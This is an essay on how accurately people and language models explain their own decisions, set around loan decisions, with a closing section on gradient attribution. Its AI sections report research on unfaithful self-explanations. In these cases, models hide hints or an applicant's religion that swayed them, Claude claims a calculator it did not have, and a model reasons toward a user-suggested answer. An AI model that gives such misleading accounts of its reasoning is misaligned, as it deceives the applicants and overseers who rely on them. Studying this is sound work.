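It also doesn't show how often people are wrong. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had mostly chosen situations where they expected people to misjudge what influenced them. But their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They found the position effect by accident, after failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the clothes.

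Even people who correctly identify what influenced them may be guessing. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the word pairs doubled the rate of expected answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. Most students gave other reasons for their answers, such as Tide being the best-known detergent. When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third said the pairs had probably had an effect. But for some answers, many more students said this than the pairs were likely to have influenced.

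In the experiment most like a loan interview, Nisbett and Wilson (1977, *The Halo Effect*) filmed a college teacher twice, once being warm and once being cold. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that these traits had made them dislike him.

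A loan officer who disliked an applicant's manner might likewise decide that her answers about money were evasive, and then sincerely give evasiveness as his reason. The experiment shows how a dislike can produce the evidence that someone later cites for it, though it didn't test judgements like the loan officer's.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using general ideas about why anyone would make them. If people used only those ideas, a stranger who saw a loan officer's decision could explain it about as well as the officer could.

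### Patients with a divided brain

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most of these patients, only the left half can speak. A researcher can show something to the right half alone, and the patient may act on it while the speaking half doesn't know why. If the researcher asks why, the patient often gives a plausible but false reason instead of saying that he doesn't know.

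Michael Gazzaniga, the neuroscientist who made these experiments famous, proposed that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

In these experiments, unlike the one with the stockings, the researcher knows what caused each particular action. But a surgeon has cut the usual route by which information about the cause would reach the half of the patient's brain that speaks. That route is intact in a loan officer. The patients therefore show that someone can explain his actions fluently and sincerely without knowing their cause, but they can't show how often people with intact brains do this.

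### Swapped photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found people with intact brains explaining choices they had not made. Participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women and pointed to the woman in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for their reasons, but for three of the pairs he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

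The 120 participants reported only 46 of the 354 swaps, or 13 per cent, as they happened. The figure rises to at most 26 per cent if everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed is included. Even with unlimited time and two faces that looked quite different, participants reported no more than 27 per cent of the swaps as they happened.

The reasons participants gave are more revealing than their failure to notice the swaps. Some named a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when the participant had picked a blonde, so these reasons can't have produced the original choice. Others fitted the face originally chosen, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that he had chosen her for her smile. Independent raters who did not know which photographs had been switched scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between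 explanations of real choices and swapped ones.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal, so that anyone who thinks people report their reasons truthfully has to argue for it. The similarity between confabulated reports and other reports doesn't justify going that far, just as true and false alibis can sound equally confident without most alibis being false. But it does mean that a loan applicant can't use the detail or confidence of an officer's explanation to judge whether he is right about his own reasons.

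Choosing between two strangers' faces also gives people little to explain. They may just like one face more and have to search for a reason when asked. A loan officer usually has a file in front of him and knows before he decides that he may have to defend his decision.

### Noticing without saying so

The 13 per cent figure includes only people who spoke up at the time. Others might have noticed a swap but kept quiet because they thought they had made a mistake, didn't care which face they had chosen, or were reluctant to accuse the experimenter of cheating.

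Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this with 64 participants, using a computer task with eight swaps in 30 rounds. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs. They reported 56 per cent of the picture swaps at the time. Of the 138 swaps they had clearly not reported, they later identified 115. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps at all, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture they were shown.

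If participants knew they had not chosen the option they were explaining, they were playing along rather than confabulating, because confabulation has to be sincere. Their answers would then be weaker evidence that people lack self-knowledge. But if a loan officer gives a reason that didn't influence his decision, the applicant is misled whether or not the officer believes it.

The second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of faces, was closer to the original, but its results were much less clear. Participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not reported at the time. They also wrongly identified about 9 per cent of the unswapped pairs as swapped, so guessing at that rate would account for about six of the 20.

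In both experiments, people's pupils were wider after a swap than when they saw the picture they had chosen, even if they said nothing. Grassi and colleagues consider this evidence that people noticed. But in the second experiment, pupils also widened for swaps that participants didn't identify at the time or later. Pupil size alone can't show whether those participants noticed and forgot, or whether their brains registered a mismatch that never became conscious.

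The samples are small too. Only 35 people in the first experiment and 21 in the second had usable pupil measurements. In the first experiment, swaps that people never identified produced no statistically significant pupil widening, but the experiment had only 16 measurements of such swaps, from 11 people.

Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of unreported detection "conclusive". That seems fair for colour photographs on a computer, but it is too strong for the original card trick, in which people saw three swaps instead of eight and held a physical photograph that seemed to prove what they had chosen. Still, the original result does not show that 87 per cent of swaps went unnoticed.

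### When people know what moved them

The most direct evidence that people can report their reasons comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Its five studies, with 1,144 participants in total, examined choices between options that differ in several respects, as loan applications do.

Each participant in the first two studies made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Morris and colleagues varied the attributes, then used a computer model to find the weights that best accounted for the person's choices. In its fullest form, the model values a home as

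value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is how much that attribute matters to the person. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen is worth 0.695 to her. One that scores 0.4 and 0.9 is worth 0.48, so she should take the larger home. No single choice reveals her weights, but 100 choices narrow them down.

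The model also allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone or giving every attribute that counts the same weight. Only 40 per cent of people weighed the attributes without a shortcut. Some earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, so they may have counted accurate descriptions of a shortcut as wrong.

After making their choices, participants said how much they had cared about each attribute. Morris and colleagues calculated how closely each person's answers matched the model's weights, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match in pattern and 0 is no relationship. The average was 0.80 in the first study and 0.86 in the second. It was 0.57 in a third study, which used real films and required people to watch the trailer of one they had chosen.

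About half of those choosing homes, and 15 per cent of those choosing films, had an easy task because they relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them the averages fell to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, which is still far better than the stocking experiment would suggest.

People were less accurate at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with about 17 per cent expected by chance.

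The remaining two studies tested whether a stranger could explain a person's choices just as well. Observers saw all of another participant's choices and earned more money the more accurately they described that person's weights. The people who had made the choices got no such bonus, but their own accounts were more accurate, with an average match 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They evidently knew something about themselves that their choices did not reveal to others. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, though they accept that people could have drawn on memories of earlier choices or private theories about their own tastes.

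These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average match of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32.

### What the table leaves out

The homes study and the stockings survey are compatible. Morris and colleagues asked participants about attributes shown to them in a table. They did not test whether participants would notice an influence that wasn't in the table, such as which home appeared on the right. Someone could report accurately that size mattered more to her than the kitchen without realising that she tended to favour the home on one side of the screen.

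The same could be true of a loan officer. He may know that he weighs debts twice as heavily as income, but not that he is harsher on applicants whose manner he dislikes. If he were asked only about the entries on the application form, his self-knowledge would look excellent, because the form has no entry for manner.

Morris and colleagues also asked about a pattern over 100 choices, whereas an applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know why one decision was made. A loan officer who usually cares most about debts may have refused her for some other reason. If he described his habits accurately, he would still mislead her about her case.

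Participants also had help. They had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. Morris, the lead researcher, suggests in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) that people miss some of their own mental processes only because they are attending to something else. He compares this to a famous experiment in which people absorbed in a task failed to see a gorilla walk through the scene. If he is right, a bank could train its officers to notice more of what sways them. But he says there is very little direct evidence for the idea, and even if it were true, it probably wouldn't apply to the most basic processes.

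Participants also varied widely in how accurately they described their choices, from almost perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues could not predict who would do well from reasoning ability, experience with homes or films, or people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves.

### Reasons that outlast the choice

Peters argues that giving reasons commits people to acting on them. Follow-ups to the photograph experiment give this some support, because people who had given reasons for a choice they never made later chose in line with those reasons.

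*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) examined how long such an effect lasts. In Singapore, 32 people chose between 20 pairs of faces on a computer, and the researchers switched five of their choices. Participants reported 17 per cent of the swaps at the time. They rated how attractive each face was later that day, and 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later. For those 25 people, the table gives the average gap, in standard deviations, between their ratings of the face they had originally chosen and the one they had rejected.

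| | Same day | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Chose without explaining | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Explained their real choice | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Explained a swapped choice | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On the same day, people who had explained a real choice preferred the face they had chosen more strongly than people who had explained nothing. Explaining a face that had been swapped for the chosen one weakened the original preference but didn't reverse it. Two weeks later, there was no meaningful difference among the three conditions.

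It isn't clear that giving reasons made the supposedly chosen face more attractive to participants. Whenever they gave an explanation, they also saw the face again, and that alone may have had the effect. An experiment could separate the two by showing some people the face without asking for an explanation.

People's beliefs about what they chose can also mislead them in the other direction. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that people confidently rejected the result they had wanted if they seemed to have reached it by the wrong action. This also changed their later preferences.

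Political choices appear harder to shift, though in a Swedish experiment, people who defended altered answers to a political survey became more willing to change their vote. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, ran a similar experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Magicians posing as researchers asked 56 people in Buenos Aires about 12 political issues, secretly reversed some of their answers, and had them justify the results. People noticed 40 per cent of the 131 reversals they had to justify, and attributed them to their own mistakes. The magicians then added up the answers to make it appear that each person sided with the other candidate. Nobody who had a preferred candidate switched.

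An online version with 3,106 participants gave much the same result. Of those whose answers had been altered, 5 per cent changed their voting intention after seeing a false score, compared with 3.9 per cent of those whose answers had not been altered. That difference could easily be due to chance. Participants let 55 per cent of the altered answers stand, but this probably overstates how many they missed, because the researchers counted an alteration as noticed only if the participant wanted to change the answer. The website also moved every altered answer to a mild position just across the midpoint, which someone with no strong view might have been happy to accept.

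Peters's argument therefore has modest support. Giving a reason can bring someone's later judgements more into line with it, at least for a while and on matters they don't feel strongly about.

### Which decisions people can explain

People seem most reliable when they deliberately compare a few stated facts and report how much each one mattered, as a loan officer does in part of his job. If he works through debts, income and credit history consistently, his account of how he weighs them deserves more trust than the stockings survey would suggest.

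This makes parity more demanding than its defenders may have intended. When people make decisions based on a form, the reasons they give may predict those decisions better than Zerilli suspected. Under parity, a network's explanations would then have to predict its decisions just as well.

People are least reliable about influences they don't think of as reasons, such as an object's position or a general dislike of someone. Hardly anyone believes that position affects quality, so people rarely consider it when explaining a choice. In lending, such influences might include an applicant's accent, or whether her file came after a very strong or very weak one.

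Bortolotti cites a large body of evidence that gender, ethnic background and appearance sway hiring decisions, and says the people making them may not know it. Morris and colleagues add that people may prefer not to know about their own biases, or may know and not want to say. A loan officer's denial that ethnicity affected his decision is therefore weak evidence that it didn't, even if he accurately describes how he weighs debts.

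Moral judgements are harder to classify. Bortolotti describes a study by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt in which people read about an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two kinds of contraception and grow closer as a result. Most people said that it was wrong, then struggled to say why. Some argued that the pair might have a baby or damage their relationship, although the story had almost ruled out both. Haidt thinks disgust produced the judgement and the arguments came later. But someone may sincerely believe that incest breaks a moral rule whatever its consequences, and then "it's just wrong" accurately reports her reason. A judge who feels that a sentence is too lenient could be in either position.

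None of these experiments tested judges, doctors or lenders at work. The participants were mostly shoppers, students and people recruited online, and little depended on what they chose. Training, written rules and questions from colleagues could make professionals more accurate about their reasons. But professionals also have reputations to protect, and they make the same kind of decision so often that it may become automatic, which could make them less accurate.

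A bank could test how accurately its loan officers report their reasons by adapting Morris and colleagues' method, which researchers have also adapted for language models. It would give each officer 100 invented applications, use his decisions to estimate how much weight he gave each factor, and compare those weights with the ones he reported. The applications would have to be invented because the factors in real files tend to be correlated. If people with heavy debts usually also have short credit histories, the bank can't tell which of the two an officer is responding to.

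To find influences the officer doesn't suspect, the bank would also have to vary things that aren't supposed to matter, such as the applicant's name, the wording of her letter or the order of the files, and then ask him whether any had affected his decisions. If he said no but his decisions had changed with these details, the bank would know it couldn't rely on his word about them when a real applicant complained.

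## How accurately language models report their own reasons

A bank that lets a language model decide on loans could test it with invented applications, as it could test its loan officers. The bank could also look inside the network for the steps that the model's explanation describes, which it can't do with an officer.

The bank needs some such test because a self-explanation is just another output of the network. A language model chooses each word of an answer based on the text so far. If someone asks why it refused an applicant, that text includes the application, the refusal and the question, and the model continues it with the kind of answer it learned largely from explanations that people wrote. The answer may be true, but a false one could sound just as plausible.

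Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, this reasoning can affect the decision, because the model uses it as input. But it can leave out factors that influenced the decision. In the loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues, an applicant's religion swayed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, and the model's reasoning seldom mentioned it.

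### Hints the models did not mention

The simplest way to check a model's explanation is to change the input and see whether the explanation mentions the change. Suppose a tester adds a line to a loan file saying that a colleague would refuse the applicant. If the model approves her without the line and refuses her with it, the line changed the decision, and a faithful explanation has to include it.

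In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted cues in models' inputs and found that the cues could bias the models' answers without appearing in their explanations. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to questions and found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, could also rely on a hint without mentioning it.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions ending in a line such as "Hint: A", chosen so that the hint changed its answer about half the time. When they asked the model to predict whether the hint would change its answer, it predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases. This resembles the shoppers' denial that the position of the stockings had mattered, although Qwen was predicting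 its own behaviour, not explaining a choice it had just made.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that planted hints are becoming less useful as a test of faithfulness. Newer models are influenced by them less often, and a model that ignores a hint passes the test without showing that its explanations are true. The researchers quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no workable test designed for the faithfulness of reasoning. Reading a model's reasoning helps only as long as people can follow it, and the researchers leave open how faithful that reasoning would be if the model had a motive to obscure it.

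### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with what they could trace inside the network. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They found two sets of steps running in parallel inside the network. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used only the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5, because 6 and 9 make 15. Together, the two results gave 95.

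The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method taught in school, in which you add the 6 and the 9, carry the one, and add the tens.

The way the model learned to add was different from the way it learned to explain addition. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, which produced the parallel steps. It learned to explain sums by imitating texts in which people describe the school method.

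The model describes a correct way to add, so anyone who followed its explanation would predict the right sum every time. An explanation can therefore let people predict a model's answers perfectly and still be false about how the model reached them. A loan applicant may not mind this, because if the bank's model does refuse people with heavy debts, she can act on that without knowing how the network compares debts with income. An engineer would care much more, because the model's real method may fail on different cases from the method it describes.

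The same researchers found that this model's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal steps, as it did when the model found the square root of 0.64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and its internal steps suggested that it had guessed. When a person suggested an answer to another version of that problem, the model chose steps that would lead to that answer.

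Three examples can't show how common each kind is. But a bank should worry about the last one, because a loan file may contain a manager's opinion, and the model might write a careful argument for whatever the manager wanted.

### Explanations that help predict decisions

Zerilli wanted explanations that let people predict what a system will do in new cases. Mayne and colleagues measured how well the self-explanations of 18 models do this, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models read short descriptions based mostly on real records, answered yes-or-no questions and explained their answers. The questions included whether an employee would soon leave and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

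A second model then guessed what the first would say about a similar case, which differed in at most two details. It guessed once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score compares its accuracy in the two conditions:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the second model guesses 80 out of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 86 with them. It gains 6 correct answers out of a possible 20, so the score is 0.30, or 30 per cent. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the guesses less accurate.

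Explanations from all 18 models made the guesses more accurate, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The explanations therefore contain real information about how a model decides, but they achieved only 11 to 36.5 per cent of the possible improvement.

A model may answer the same question differently on another try, so some of that shortfall is unavoidable, but not all of it. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who always knew the model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, compared with the 35.6 per cent its explanations achieved, and 91 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with 34.9 per cent.

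The explanations were most useful for predicting diagnoses of diabetes, with an average score of 42.8 per cent, and least useful for moral dilemmas, with 6 per cent. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women changed places, it swerved, so its choice had depended on the victims' sex, which was not part of the principle it had given.

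Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their guesser models to the wrong answer. Across the ten models for which they list figures, the rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8 to 15.1 per cent, and the two smallest models had the highest rates. GPT-5.2's rate was 7.7 per cent. At that rate, about 77 in every 1,000 letters from a bank would give the wrong idea of how its model would treat a similar applicant.

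In the income data, changes in education and occupation led to misleading explanations more often than changes in race or sex. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting complicated judgements into words and were not concealing social bias. Their results fit that conclusion, but Arcuschin and colleagues' finding about religion shows that models can also leave out a sensitive influence, and an average over thousands of cases could easily hide an influence that matters only occasionally.

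No people took this test, so a bank can't use it to judge whether its model's explanations would predict decisions as well as its loan officers' do.

### Whether models know themselves better than others do

A sensible explanation might help someone predict a model's answers even if another model wrote it. To test whether a model's own explanations help more, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the same scale. GPT-5 models' own explanations, for example, scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for the replacements.

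The researchers take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Some models could have gained their advantage by rereading their own reasoning. But the Gemma models, which write no reasoning before answering, also had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

In every model family, the outsiders' explanations were about nine-tenths as useful as the model's own. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson expected that a stranger could explain a person's decision about as well as the person who made it.

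The models might also have done better by drawing on their general opinions rather than by introspecting. A model that treats age as the main risk factor for heart disease will probably base its decision on age and then cite age, because the same opinion shapes both the decision and the explanation. Another model may have a different opinion. Such an explanation could still be useful to a loan applicant, but it would omit any influence outside the model's opinions about lending, such as how formally she wrote.

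### Reporting how much each factor counted

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest comparison with people. Morris, who led the study of people choosing homes, co-wrote it.

Researchers further trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on choices made by 100 imaginary characters. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

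Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights each model had learned. In separate conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The models couldn't work out the weights by looking back at their choices, and they couldn't rely much on common sense because the weights were random. The table shows how closely each model's reported weights matched the ones it used, on the same scale as in the human studies, where 1 is a perfect match.

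| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the extra training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the researchers had not trained | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The researchers had the models practise by showing them correct reports for some characters, then tested them on others. The last row is the most promising for a bank, because the practice also helped the models report preferences they already had. A bank could have its model practise on cases where the bank knows the right weights, in the hope that the model would then describe its ordinary lending decisions more accurately.

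These figures don't require much information about quantities, although Plunkett and colleagues call the reports quantitative. Suppose a model correctly reported whether each attribute counted for or against an option, but gave every attribute the same strength. If the true weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, its reports would still correlate with them at about 0.87. (This is a simple calculation, not one of their results.) A correlation of 0.54 or even 0.75 could therefore come from reports that usually get the direction right but contain little information about the amounts. An applicant probably already knows that debts count against her and wants to know how much.

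People choosing homes scored 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies by Morris and colleagues, and people choosing films scored 0.57. Plunkett and colleagues point out that the models came close to the best human results after practice, but the two designs differ, so the scores are hard to compare. People described their own tastes just after making 100 choices, which they could remember. The models described characters' tastes without seeing any choices, which seems harder, but they had practised with correct answers and had to report only five weights instead of nine.

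The human studies also allowed for people who took shortcuts, while Plunkett and colleagues assumed that the models always added up weighted attributes. Unlike Morris and colleagues, they didn't use observers, so they didn't test whether the models knew more about their own preferences than an outsider could learn from the models' choices.

The researchers acknowledge that the models may not have introspected. When a model was trained to make Macbeth's choices, it may also have learned to describe his taste without examining its own workings. The models, like the people, only had to report on attributes that someone had listed for them, so a good score wouldn't show that they could identify an influence nobody had asked about.

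### Training a model to explain its workings

Li and colleagues ran experiments on a network to find out what happens inside it, then trained a copy of the network to describe what they found. They also trained a different model to explain the same network, to see whether the copy would do better.

In the test with hints, the model had to say whether the hint would change the answer and what the answer would be. Qwen3-8B got both parts right 8.9 per cent of the time before the training and 83.4 per cent after. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, reached 58.1 per cent after the same training on Qwen's behaviour.

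In a harder test, the researchers overwrote part of the network's internal activity. For example, while Qwen was completing "Paris is the capital of", they could insert activity from a sentence about Rome. The trained copy correctly predicted the effect in 64 per cent of cases, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama and 5 per cent for Qwen without the training.

Li and colleagues also trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular patterns inside Llama 3.1 8B. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B did better than a much larger model from the same family, but Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1 8B, did about as well as the copy. The advantage may therefore come from having similar internals rather than from being the same network, and Li and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They also note that this isn't strictly self-explanation, because the training changes the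 explaining copy but not the original.

A bank wouldn't need this training to learn whether a hint or a debt affected a decision, because it could change the application and run the model again. The training would be more useful for questions about the model's internals, where experiments take longer. With less than 1 per cent of the available training examples, Llama reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final scores at describing its own patterns. Li and colleagues still want people to check such descriptions by other methods when the stakes are high.

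### What a model can put into words

People seem better at reporting factors they deliberately compare than influences they never think about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a somewhat similar division in Anthropic's Claude models.

At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the chance of each word the model might write, either next or later on. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a pattern of numbers for each word that makes the model more likely to write it if a suitable context arises. The J-space is their name for the activity made up of a few of these patterns at a time. It accounts for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's internal activity.

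In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. The model was about to say soccer, but it said rugby when they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". They then divided the model's internal representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which carried only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the part outside it. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

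So what Claude reports depends on a small part of what it represents. This matters because its other behaviour doesn't always depend on the same part. It does in some cases, such as when Claude is asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has. Claude first represents "spider" without writing it, and when the researchers swapped in "ant", the answer changed from eight to six. Similar swaps worked on 70 per cent of 50 questions.

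Other tasks didn't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, Claude said French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. They found much the same with eight passages. A lending model might fail similarly if an applicant's casual tone affected its decision through a route that its explanations don't draw on. The researchers didn't test loans or any other decision about a person.

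A model may also be able to report something it doesn't normally put into words. When Claude was breaking lines of text at the right width, the J-space contained no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, a number appeared there and Claude answered correctly. A bank should ask its model directly whether an applicant's religion affected a decision, rather than rely on the model to mention it. The answer would still need checking, since counting the letters in a line is easier than identifying what caused a decision.

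Models seem to rely partly on their written reasoning to reach an answer. Suppressing the J-space harmed Claude's performance on maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the related patterns from the J-space largely undid the improvement. This gives some support for applying Peters's idea to machines, because training the model on what it would say also changed how it behaved.

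The method for finding these patterns is approximate, and in its basic form misses concepts that the model has no single word for. Gurnee and colleagues were also studying their own company's models, though with some outside scrutiny. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the report was still changing while they discussed it with the team, partly in response to their questions.

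### Reports that change with the wording

A model's reports about itself can also depend on how people describe its tools. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the models had to describe their current state and rate how unpleasant it was from 1 to 7.

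In some runs, each model could use a tool described as relieving strain and returning the model to a neutral state. The tool made no difference to the task, and none of the 200 runs succeeded. But the models' ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 went from "frustrated" (a rating of 5) to "cautiously optimistic" (a rating of 3). In other runs, a tool with a neutral description had less effect. In two of the four models, the effect persisted even when they were told to ignore the comforting language.

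The models chose when to use the tool, so if they used it when their ratings were unusually high, some of the fall might have happened anyway. The experiment also concerned models' reports about their states, not their reasons for decisions. Szeider accepts that the wording may have changed an internal state, which the reports then described accurately. Still, a bank shouldn't treat a model's statement that it feels confident about an applicant as evidence about her.

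Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that current tests of faithfulness suit self-explanations. A model may give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice. Removing a comma can change its answer, so if a tester changes an applicant's debts and the answer changes, the tester can't be sure that the debts were the reason. If a tester deletes the words that should matter, the model may still give the same answer by relying on what it learned in training. For instance, it can still judge whether a review is favourable after the tester removes every word that expresses an opinion.

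These are good reasons to improve the tests. A tester can run each application many times and compare the effect of changing the debts with the effect of changing a comma. She can use real records instead of artificial ones, as Mayne and colleagues mostly did. The review example is a weaker objection. If removing the words that supposedly decided the answer changes nothing, the explanation is probably false, as Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves acknowledge.

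They also claim that language models have no access to the processes that produce their answers. The experiments by Li and Gurnee and their colleagues count against a claim this broad, because models could report some of what was happening inside them, at least after training or when asked the right question.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want people to treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate. A model could set out the case for and against a loan and leave the decision to an officer, who could check each point against the file. That would work whether or not those points had influenced the model. It wouldn't help an applicant the model had already refused, because a good argument for refusing her may not tell her what to change. Before sending her a letter that gives her debts as the reason, the bank should rerun her application with lower debts and see whether the model approves it.

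## How input attribution works and what it leaves out

A bank can rerun a loan application with lower debts to see how that one change would affect the score. Input attribution is an attempt to divide the whole score among the entries on the application. It doesn't require the model to write an explanation, so it works for networks that only produce a number.

If a model's score were a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's share would be obvious. Suppose a bank's refusal score is 0.6 × debts + 0.2 × missed payments, and an applicant has one unit of debt and two missed payments. Her score is 1.0, of which debts account for 0.6 and missed payments for 0.4. In a deep network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so the score has no natural division. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is an unknown share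 for every input but only one prediction to match, so infinitely many sets of shares would fit. Each method therefore has to add its own rules about what a share is.

### The plain gradient

The simplest method measures how fast the score changes when one entry changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it on a network that recognises objects in photographs. For entry i, the result is

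gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Here f is the network's score, xᵢ is the value of entry i, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes when only xᵢ changes. If the gradient for debts is 0.3 per £1,000, an extra £10 of debt raises the refusal score by about 0.003. This method takes very little computation because a computer can find the gradients for every entry in a single backward pass through the layers.

The gradient can be zero even when an entry matters a great deal. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose x is an applicant's debts in tens of thousands of pounds, and she owes £20,000, so x is 2. A slightly smaller debt wouldn't change her score, so the gradient is zero. The gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, but her debts are the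 only reason her score is 1 and not 0.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors solved this problem by measuring each entry's contribution against a reference input, called a baseline. They argue that people do something similar when they blame a cause, comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. For photographs, the usual baseline is an all-black image. A loan form has no obvious equivalent, since an applicant with zero in every box would have no debts but no income either. A bank might use an average applicant, or one it had just approved.

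Their method, Integrated Gradients, calculates

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where x is the application, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the application. The integral is the average gradient along the straight line between them. In practice, the computer moves from the baseline to the application in small equal steps, finds the gradient at each one, averages the results and multiplies by how far the entry moved. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the exact answer.

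For the applicant who owes £20,000, with no debt as the baseline, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the 2-unit change in her debts gives them a share of 1, which is the whole rise in her score.

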